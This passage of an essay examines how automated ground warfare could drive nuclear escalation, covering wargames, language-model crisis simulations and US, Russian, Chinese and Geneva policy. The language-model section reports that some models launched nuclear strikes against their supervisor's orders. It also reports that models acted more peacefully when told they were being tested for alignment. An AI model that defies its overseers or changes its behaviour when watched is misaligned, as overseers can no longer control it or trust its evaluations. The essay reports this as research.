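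- The target serves both kinds of forces. A Russian early-warning radar watches for nuclear missiles but also tracks satellites, so the United States might attack it to protect its own satellites.
- The attacker's purpose is unclear. A submarine crew can't tell whether its pursuers are after attack submarines, nuclear missile submarines or both.
- The attacker hits a nuclear weapon by mistake. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, as can the missiles of Russia's Iskander system.

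The third problem is especially relevant to autonomous weapons, because software that recognises a launcher perfectly still can't see which warhead it carries. Suppose a region contains 40 identical launchers, 4 of them with nuclear warheads, and an automated force destroys 10 at random. The chance that it hits at least one nuclear launcher is

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = about 70%

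Losing one or two nuclear launchers would hardly weaken Russia's arsenal. But if robots and drones destroyed all ten in an hour, Russia would have little time to find out whether the attackers were hunting conventional missiles or starting a disarming strike. Laird thinks Russia would suspect a disarming strike. It already sees American precision weapons, backed by missile defences, as a threat to its nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons would add to that.

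A ground force usually reaches fewer of these targets than aircraft and missiles do. But its commanders might send robots on a one-way raid against a headquarters or missile base that they would never ask soldiers to attack. Acton and colleagues similarly argue that navies could use uncrewed underwater vehicles more aggressively because no crew is at risk.

The Pentagon has acknowledged at least part of this danger. Its 2019 report on the Chinese military, cited in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, admits that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could create nuclear "use-or-lose pressures".

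The United States could misread attacks too. Acton and colleagues warn that if China disabled American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past missile defences in the Pacific, Washington might think a nuclear attack was coming. Even if it didn't, it might fear losing the satellites and communications it would need to find and destroy China's nuclear missiles later, and feel pressure to act while it still could. In 2018, the American government explicitly threatened nuclear use in response to attacks on such systems. Its 2022 review referred more vaguely to "a narrow range" of other strategic-level attacks.

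A government threatened by damage to a radar would more likely respond first by dispersing its mobile missiles or putting bombers on alert than by using nuclear weapons. These steps protect the forces and make a nuclear first strike less urgent, but the other side might mistake them for preparations to launch.

Several attacks of this kind in recent wars drew no nuclear response. Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radars in 2024, and in June 2025 they destroyed or damaged strategic bombers at several Russian air bases. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. A closer test came in May 2025, when Indian missiles hit Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The two countries announced a ceasefire the same day. It is hard to tell whether deterrence worked or the fighting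 stopped just in time.

Large nuclear arsenals are also hard to destroy. An attacker would have to find nearly all of the enemy's mobile launchers and missile submarines, pass on their positions and hit them almost simultaneously, while the enemy hid and moved them and jammed signals. Horowitz and colleagues note that even a small chance that one weapon would survive could deter such an attack. SIPRI's researchers expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure but think smaller ones, such as those of Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Acton and colleagues found that Chinese and Russian experts generally don't consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk. A government that discounts accidents and misunderstandings is more likely to assume that a strike on its radar was deliberate.

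### Delegated and automated launch

Leaders who fear they will have no time to decide can change the rules for using nuclear weapons before or during a war. One option is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors detect an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Another is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Horowitz worries that faster conventional warfare could make both options more attractive. He adds that people under time pressure rely more on quick, intuitive judgement than on careful thought.

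Some states are much more exposed to this risk than others. The SIPRI paper describes Russia and the United States as keeping some forces ready to launch within minutes, while France has no launch-on-warning policy. In peacetime, China and India typically keep warheads apart from their launchers, so they would need longer to launch, although the Pentagon thinks China is moving towards launch on warning. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike alone, whereas China may require a collective decision. Requiring a second person's approval slows a launch but gives someone a chance to notice a mistake.

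Leaders have delegated the decision to use nuclear weapons to other people before. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorised subordinates to use them in various circumstances. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the usual account, a person still made the final decision, and the system was meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack, not to respond to a conventional defeat.

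Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government losing a conventional war might automate nuclear launch because it fears the enemy will kill its leaders, or because it wants to make a nuclear threat more believable. A president who threatens nuclear war over a province may be bluffing, since retaliation could destroy the country, but a computer would carry out the threat regardless.

The two researchers tested the idea on British members of parliament and the public. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read that he had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other a computer would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO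 attack. Each member of the public read one version, and the MPs read both.

| Automated threat compared with one under Putin's control | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO attacks | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| People are more willing to back down | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
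| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first public survey, an explicit nuclear threat reduced support for using missiles and aircraft even without automation, from 54% after the vague warning to 45%.

The MPs gave almost the same average estimate of the chance of nuclear use in both versions, 38.5% with Putin in control and 39.1% with the computer, but they were less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker. Backing down from an unprecedented machine may also be easier to justify to voters than backing down from Putin.

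These results suggest that a losing government might be tempted to make an automated threat, but only modestly. In the first survey, the automated version said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later two surveys dropped that sentence, and the second public survey no longer showed a clear effect on willingness to back down. People who read the automated version were also told that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this without revealing its code, and it would have strong reason to bluff. The experiments measured how people respond to an automated threat and did not test whether a leader would risk making one.

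Most leaders probably wouldn't automate nuclear launch, because they would be giving up control over the most important decision they could face. In 1983, Soviet warning equipment falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a malfunction. An automatic launch system would have no officer to make that judgment. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves in 2022 to human control of nuclear use, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this principle and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A government could also keep a pledge of human control and still give launch authority to a frightened general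 near the front.

### How much difference speed makes

Cold War history suggests that new nuclear weapons, precision targeting and attacks on command systems rarely create reasons to escalate by themselves, but can speed up escalation that has other political and military causes. The finding comes from the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, whose work Grauer summarises. On this view, a robot army would be most dangerous in a war in which the losing government already thought it was fighting for survival.

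The balance of robot forces between the two sides may matter as much as the pace of the fighting. If only one side has effective robot forces, the other may rely more on nuclear weapons, even in peacetime. In 2020, Laird expected Russia to do this, partly because it couldn't afford to match American autonomous weapons. Russia has since lowered its stated nuclear threshold, but it has also built huge numbers of drones, so it hasn't simply chosen nuclear weapons over robots. Horowitz and colleagues point out that cheap commercial technology could instead help weaker states catch up. If those states could defend themselves with robots, they would have less need to threaten nuclear war.

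A short war also leaves less time for an accidental nuclear exchange. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models how conventional strength affects both the balance of power and the length of a war, and how that length affects the chance of such an exchange. For example, if each day of fighting carries a 0.1% chance of an accidental exchange, the total risk is about 1% over 10 days and 9.5% over 100 days. A 10-day war would have to be about ten times as dangerous per day to carry the same total risk as the 100-day war.

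A war fought at machine speed could be more dangerous if leaders had only hours to make decisions that now take weeks. But the war could still be long. Two evenly matched robot armies might destroy each other's machines for months while the front barely moved. Their governments would then have more time to negotiate, but there would also be more time for one side to mistakenly attack a radar or missile launcher that is part of the other's nuclear forces.

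## What wargames and simulations show about escalation

There has been no war between automated armies to study, so researchers have had people, and more recently language models (the software behind chatbots), act out crises in wargames. A game can show that a path to war is plausible and why the players took it, but not how likely a real government would be to take it, partly because the players lose nothing if they start a war.

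### RAND's game in East Asia

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) is based on the wargame that comes closest to a war between automated forces. In the game, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the work, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

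The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation that publishes security research, describes how the game went:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The carrier was old-fashioned enough to manage without it.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
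3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board. These were the first deaths in the game.
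7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory.

The American side said that if play had continued, it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves supports a slightly different explanation, that escalation occurred because the machines were hard to understand. It began with a blockade that made sense to China's AI but not to the Americans, and grew because sinking an empty ship seemed to carry little risk. Blockades and submarine hunts are slow, so people probably had time to think during them. Wong's summary, that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage", fits both explanations. RAND would have needed to replay the scenario with slower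 systems to separate them.

Some players also changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to signal resolve, on the theory that an enemy will be more careful around a weapon that fires without human approval. But the enemy can't see the setting, and China's behavior in the game changed little.

The game gave some support to the idea that crewed forces deter better than uncrewed ones. It also suggested that an ally might not see replacing crewed forces with robots as a weaker commitment. Both could be true, since the ally and the enemy may judge the same robots differently. The ally might then feel safe behind a robot garrison that the enemy didn't take very seriously.

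RAND's most useful idea may be its distinction between who makes the decisions and who is on the battlefield. According to the Sasakawa account, RAND considered escalation less likely when people decide and machines fight, as was mostly true of Japan and the United States, and much more likely when machines decide and people are at risk, as was mostly true of China. A drawback of the safer arrangement was that it left China to choose when to escalate.

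A fully automated ground force would have machines in both roles. Its own losses would provoke less anger, but people would have little chance to stop its mistakes. If the enemy still had soldiers in the field, those mistakes would kill them and give the enemy's government the stronger reason to retaliate. A government that automates its army therefore can't judge the risk of escalation from its own casualties alone.

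### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. In the game, the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", Wong said. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested the effect of such deaths more directly by running games that differed only in whether an aircraft had a crew.

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and all four people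 on board had died.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If losing a crew had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that the three teams proposing strikes were exactly the three that lost one. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small experiment, though a few unusual players could have swayed a team's decision. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment with military officers also supported the result.

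All four drone teams responded to the attack. One moved future flights further from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another threatened sanctions, planned to send fighters with the next drone and warned that it would strike after any further attack. The other two chose shows of strength, such as flying another reconnaissance mission. All three teams that had lost a crew wanted to weaken Katunia's ability to attack again. At least two of those three worried that retaliation would escalate out of control but recommended it anyway.

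Real events show a similar pattern, though less clearly. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, President Nixon sent a large naval force and ordered no strikes. Presidents may choose a milder response than military planners recommend.

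The result supports the idea that leaders would tolerate the loss of a few robots, but the restraint came from people who heard about the loss and then decided what to do. In a flash war, software would fire back before any planning staff could notice that nobody had died. An army would have to write such restraint into the software's rules, for example by allowing a stronger response only when people have been killed.

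Scale matters too. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to provoke stronger responses once they reduce a state's ability to operate.

Drones may also make clashes more common, as Gartzke argued. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi 2026) reports a talk in which Lin-Greenberg also predicted more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. That could leave the total risk of war higher or lower. Suppose crewed forces would have ten clashes, each with a 5% chance of becoming a war. The chance of at least one war is about 40%. If robots cut the chance per clash to 2%, the total risk rises to about 45% if the number of clashes triples, but falls to about 33% if it only doubles. Wargames that begin with the shootdown can't show which is more likely, because they don't measure how often shootdowns would happen.

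### A rival with unknown AI

A government facing robots will usually know roughly how many there are but not how their software makes decisions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the closest test of the effects of this ignorance, a set of games from early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security, and all played the government of Green, a nuclear-armed state whose small ally, Orange, had a dispute at sea with another nuclear-armed state, Purple.

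CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. They received the same briefing except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew how much AI Purple used in its military and government, and the other knew only that Purple had some. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated whatever the players did:

- In the first round the crisis began, and each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military options.
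- In the second, Purple's missiles hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four advisers from Green.
- In the third, Purple struck across the region, hitting Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in overall strategy, in which parts of Purple's military network they chose to attack, or in how much nuclear risk they saw. But in the third round, players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose a significantly stronger conventional attack. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or hitting hard in the hope of ending the fight early.

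CSIS varied what players knew about Purple's AI, and every group faced a rival that had AI. The experiment therefore does not fully support CSIS's main conclusion, that varying levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Purple also followed a script, so no software made decisions in the game, and the players never had to deal with an enemy that moved faster than they did.

With 14 or 15 people in each group and one yes-or-no choice per person, a trial can reliably detect only gaps of about 50 percentage points or more, so finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a smaller one. The one significant difference could also be due to chance. CSIS describes six main comparisons between the groups, and even if AI made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

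The third-round result is still worth taking seriously, because it makes sense and real governments would be in the position of the uninformed group. An army may not have considered that keeping its targeting rules secret could lead the enemy to hit harder once fighting starts.

Players who knew about Purple's AI leaned towards attacking the systems that helped its leaders decide, hoping to slow the crisis down, while the others preferred to attack its weapons. Some players worried that if they cut Purple's networks, its software would keep giving advice based on old information, and the advice would get worse. A robot ground force that lost contact with headquarters might similarly keep attacking after its government had agreed to stop.

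### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also had language models play the leader in wargames and simulations. These models are more relevant to headquarters, where staff might ask one for options or let it draft orders. Ground robots are steered by different software, which mostly recognises objects in camera images, plans a route and applies rules about when to fire.

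In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 later models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

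In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely modelled on the Cold War. On every turn, each leader announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

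| Share of games in which the model went at least this far | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or other signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the percentages mean that 32 of the 42 sides used tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, though models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they made the other side give way.

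GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons much more often in games with a deadline. It used them when playing one of its six sides in games without a deadline, and all eight of its sides in games with one. This seems to support the fear that a state losing quickly would turn to nuclear weapons, though part of the effect may come from the way the games end. A player who launches on the last turn never faces the retaliation that a real government would have to live with. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the scenario.

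The simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and informed only that model. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Those choices were already close to all-out war, which is partly why an accident could so easily lead to it. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

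League and Dawson (2026), researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar results but didn't get them at first. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they gave AI players a long-running border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

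League and Dawson suggest that the escalation comes from the goals the models are given in a game, not from a lasting tendency in the models. Others blame the models' training text, which contains a lot about threats and deterrence and less about backing down. League and Dawson ran three versions of their game only a few times each, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because he gave the models both a menu of moves and a conflict to win. They propose running a single scenario a few hundred times with a single model, changing one of these features at a time.

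If League and Dawson are right, and models show restraint only when they choose their own aims, they will rarely show it in military use, because a military system nearly always has a goal that someone else has set, such as holding a road or retaking a town. A commander could add a second goal, such as avoiding a wider war, but the three versions didn't test how a model would weigh one against the other.

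Caution can also fail to prevent war. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI and a group of people each played America's National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The people sent tougher signals early on, escorting ships through a Chinese blockade and telling China that they regarded its attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down. The AI acted more cautiously, and China invaded. A single game of each kind is weak evidence, but the results suggest that a low escalation score doesn't necessarily mean a low risk of war. In RAND's game, by contrast, China escalated after the early American moves.

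### The same question, asked again

Long games are hard to compare because every turn depends on the one before. A simpler method is to describe a situation and ask for one decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese models DeepSeek and GLM. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team placed different countries in the decision-maker's role, sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

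In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. ERNIE, a Chinese model, chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini was the model that most often chose to use nuclear weapons, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also most often chose not to escalate, in 58%.

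These rates are much lower than Payne's, where most sides ended up using nuclear weapons. One reason is that these rates count decisions, while Payne's count games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 26% of such games. Payne found 64% to 86%, so the number of turns explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from a running conflict in which each side responds to the other's last move, from the pressure to win, or from differences between the models, since only GPT-5.2 was in both experiments.

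The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. The researchers ran the models with their usual degree of randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time, so an army could probably get steadier answers by holding both constant. But a staff officer who asks once and gets a confident recommendation can't tell whether asking again would produce a different one.

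The models' choices also depended on details of the prompt. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were deciding for North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. A losing government that asked a model for advice would include both in its prompt.

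Models may also behave differently when they know that someone is testing them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Each model rated 32 situations ten times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 20.7. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from about 27 to almost zero.

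The models' priorities also changed. Without the sentence, the probability of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20. With it, civilian deaths were the most important for 12, mainly because success and public support counted for less. An adviser could therefore seem more peaceful than it is if a military made it obvious that it was being tested. These results don't show how the models would behave in a real headquarters, where the stakes, information and instructions would be different.

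### Where the methods agree

The best-supported finding is that people respond less strongly to the loss of machines than to the loss of lives. It appears in Lin-Greenberg's controlled games, in RAND's free-form one and in some real crises. Language models fit the pattern less well. In Chupilkin's test without the extra sentence, raising the forecast of military deaths from low to high affected the models' willingness to start a war less than a third as much as changing the probability of success did. The forecast didn't specify whose soldiers would die, so the result doesn't cleanly measure concern for one's own side. Still, an AI adviser may not hesitate as leaders do after a crew is killed, or ignore the loss of a robot as they can.

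There is weaker agreement that trouble starts when one side can't tell what the other's decisions mean. In RAND's game the confusion came from the pointless-looking blockade, and in CSIS's it came from the unknown extent of Purple's AI. Payne's models also misread each other. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. Human leaders misread each other too, so these games don't show that machines are harder to read than people, although the blockade suggests that machines can go wrong in unfamiliar ways.

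The methods don't agree on speed because hardly any of them tested it. RAND's conclusion comes from one game. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to consider one incident, CSIS's players faced a script, and Payne's deadlines limited the length of a war without making either side's forces faster.

No one has properly tested escalation between robot armies on land. RAND's game took place at sea and in the air, as did a crisis game that Breaking Defense (2024) described, in which China and the United States both sent large uncrewed forces to the South China Sea. The tactical game by Tarraf and colleagues put robotic vehicles on land, but it covered how two company-sized units fight, not whether their governments would widen the war. Ships can sail out of range, as the fleets did at the end of RAND's game, but an army that withdraws gives up territory. Games at sea might therefore make it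 look easier to stop fighting than it would be on land.

A more direct test would give many teams the same border clash and vary only the time they have to intervene between one side's shot and the other's automatic reply, with an hour for some teams and a minute for others. If the fast games ended in wider wars much more often, that would be the first good evidence that speed, and not just confusion or loss of life, drives escalation. Language models could play such a game hundreds of times in a few hours, but repeating it with one model would only measure that model more precisely, so people would have to play it too.

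## Ways to keep a fast land war under political control

A government can limit what its robots may do before it knows how much speed drives escalation. It can build some limits into a vehicle's software on its own, while others need a rival's agreement. Most of the proposals are meant to prevent escalation that nobody ordered or to reduce the pressure to use nuclear weapons, and hardly any would stop a government that had already decided on war.

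### Limits in the software

The most basic limit is an area and a time, such as "attack armoured vehicles on this road until six in the morning". This keeps a clash from spreading by itself, because robots outside the area are not authorised to join in. But it requires each robot to measure its position accurately. A robot that loses satellite navigation can estimate its position from its wheels and motion sensors, but the error grows as it drives. If the error is 2% of the distance driven, the robot can be 200 metres off after 10 km, which is enough to put a scout on the wrong side of a river. Setting the boundary one kilometre short of the river would allow for 50 km of driving without satellite navigation, but the army would then have to guard the strip in between with soldiers or leave it empty.

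Area limits suit a static border better than an offensive, because an army that advances 20 km a day has to redraw them constantly, and tired staff officers will tend to draw them too large.

A cap on automatic response lets each robot fire a set number of shots in reply before it must wait for a person's permission to fire again. With a cap of one automatic shot per robot, the shooting in the river battle would stop in about the 15th minute, after 60 missiles instead of 360. An enemy who knew about the cap could send 30 cheap decoys to use up one platoon's automatic shots, then attack while the robots waited for permission.

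A recall order tells every robot to stop firing and withdraw. It may matter most when a government is losing fast, because that government has little reason to accept a ceasefire if the winner's machines might not stop. Jamming could keep the order from getting through, but a short order is much harder to jam than the video an operator needs. Suppose a camera sends a million bits a second, while the recall order is 600 bits long, including a digital signature that proves it is genuine. If a transmitter of the same power spreads those 600 bits over a minute, it puts 100,000 times as much energy into each bit. If both signals use the same band of frequencies, a jammer would need roughly 100,000 times as much power to drown out the order, though hills would still block it.

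An army can also make permission to attack expire unless headquarters renews it. With 30-minute permissions, every robot stops attacking within half an hour of a ceasefire, even if no message gets through. But an enemy could stop the whole force from attacking by jamming the renewals for half an hour. Six-hour permissions reduce that danger, but the robots could keep attacking for up to six hours after a ceasefire. Generals would probably want six-hour permissions on the first day of an offensive, and their governments might not notice the choice until they needed a ceasefire.

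### Soldiers at the border

An army could keep soldiers at its most sensitive borders and hold its automated units 20 km back. At 30 km an hour, the robots would need 40 minutes to reach the border, longer than the half-hour leaders needed to order a halt in the river example. The rule would have to cover artillery too, since many guns can hit the border from 20 km away.

Stationing soldiers at the border requires infantry, which an army that bought robots because it was short of soldiers may not have. Soldiers there would make an accidental clash less likely but harder for a government to forgive, because a lost crew provokes a stronger response than a lost drone, as Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggested.

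### Separate command posts

Separating nuclear from conventional command posts would reduce the pressure to use nuclear weapons, because an enemy could attack the conventional ones without seeming to prepare a disarming strike. Separation requires new bunkers, radars and communications lines, which are expensive and take years to build. A state may also prefer to mix the two, hoping that an enemy won't attack a headquarters that might control nuclear missiles. Separate nuclear command posts are also easier to identify for an attacker who wants to destroy them.

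A simpler option is for the attacker to give its robots a list of places they may not attack. This works for a large fixed radar if the attacker's intelligence is correct. It does little to protect mobile launchers, and it gives the defender a reason to park ordinary rocket artillery beside the protected radar.

### The American directive

American rules already contain some of these limits. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomy requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to break off or ask an operator before continuing. The military also has to be able to switch off a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. But the directive sets no maximum area or time, so a commander could order robots to hold a whole district for a week and still comply with it.

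Three senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three have to approve them again before they reach the troops. The same applies when engineers make an existing weapon autonomous, or change an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or missions so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Requiring new approval for such changes is a sensible way to handle software updates, at least within one country.

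One exemption from the senior review, important for land war, covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed robots by attacking equipment rather than people. A robot that automatically shoots an enemy robot to protect the one beside it seems to qualify, and the river battle began to grow through this kind of shooting. Testing rules and rules of engagement would still apply, but the senior officials might never consider how thousands of these weapons would behave against similar ones on the enemy's side.

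The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver or change to the directive, and to submit a yearly report on approved and deployed autonomous weapons through 2029. These reports would help in peacetime, but a week-long war could end before anyone read them.

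The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the policy makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate, since American officials argue that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. It has led to some confusion inside the Pentagon. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", though the directive doesn't require that.

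On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Parts of the 2023 version may therefore already be out of date. Horowitz, who worked on that version in government, told NOTUS that the update didn't worry him much because the military wants reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to require human judgment over the use of force by law.

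The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to keep autonomous weapons under human control in its draft of the yearly defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the draft's main requirements: operators who can supervise the weapon, a way to intervene or stop it, a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and records of how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. Such a database could have been useful before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was unclear whether the Senate's text would survive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would check the testing.

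The pressure to field robots quickly works against these measures. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to a memo that Vincent obtained, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

### Russia and China

Russia has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough to govern autonomous weapons, without a separate treaty. It also seems to use such weapons. Just Security reports that Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. The drone can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control.

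In 2018 China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that China could build a fully automated ground force and still support the ban. The definition covered only weapons with several extreme features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could teach itself to exceed what people expected of it. A ground robot that obeys a recall order and learns nothing in the field would fall outside that definition, even if it attacked trucks without approval.

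### How Geneva lost the word "negotiate"

A treaty that required a person to approve each attack would stop the chain at its first step, because decisions could be only as fast as the people making them. Diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats were already thinking about such a veto.

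The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that negotiations begin. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces what happened to the wording.

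| Stage of the conference | What states would commit to |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

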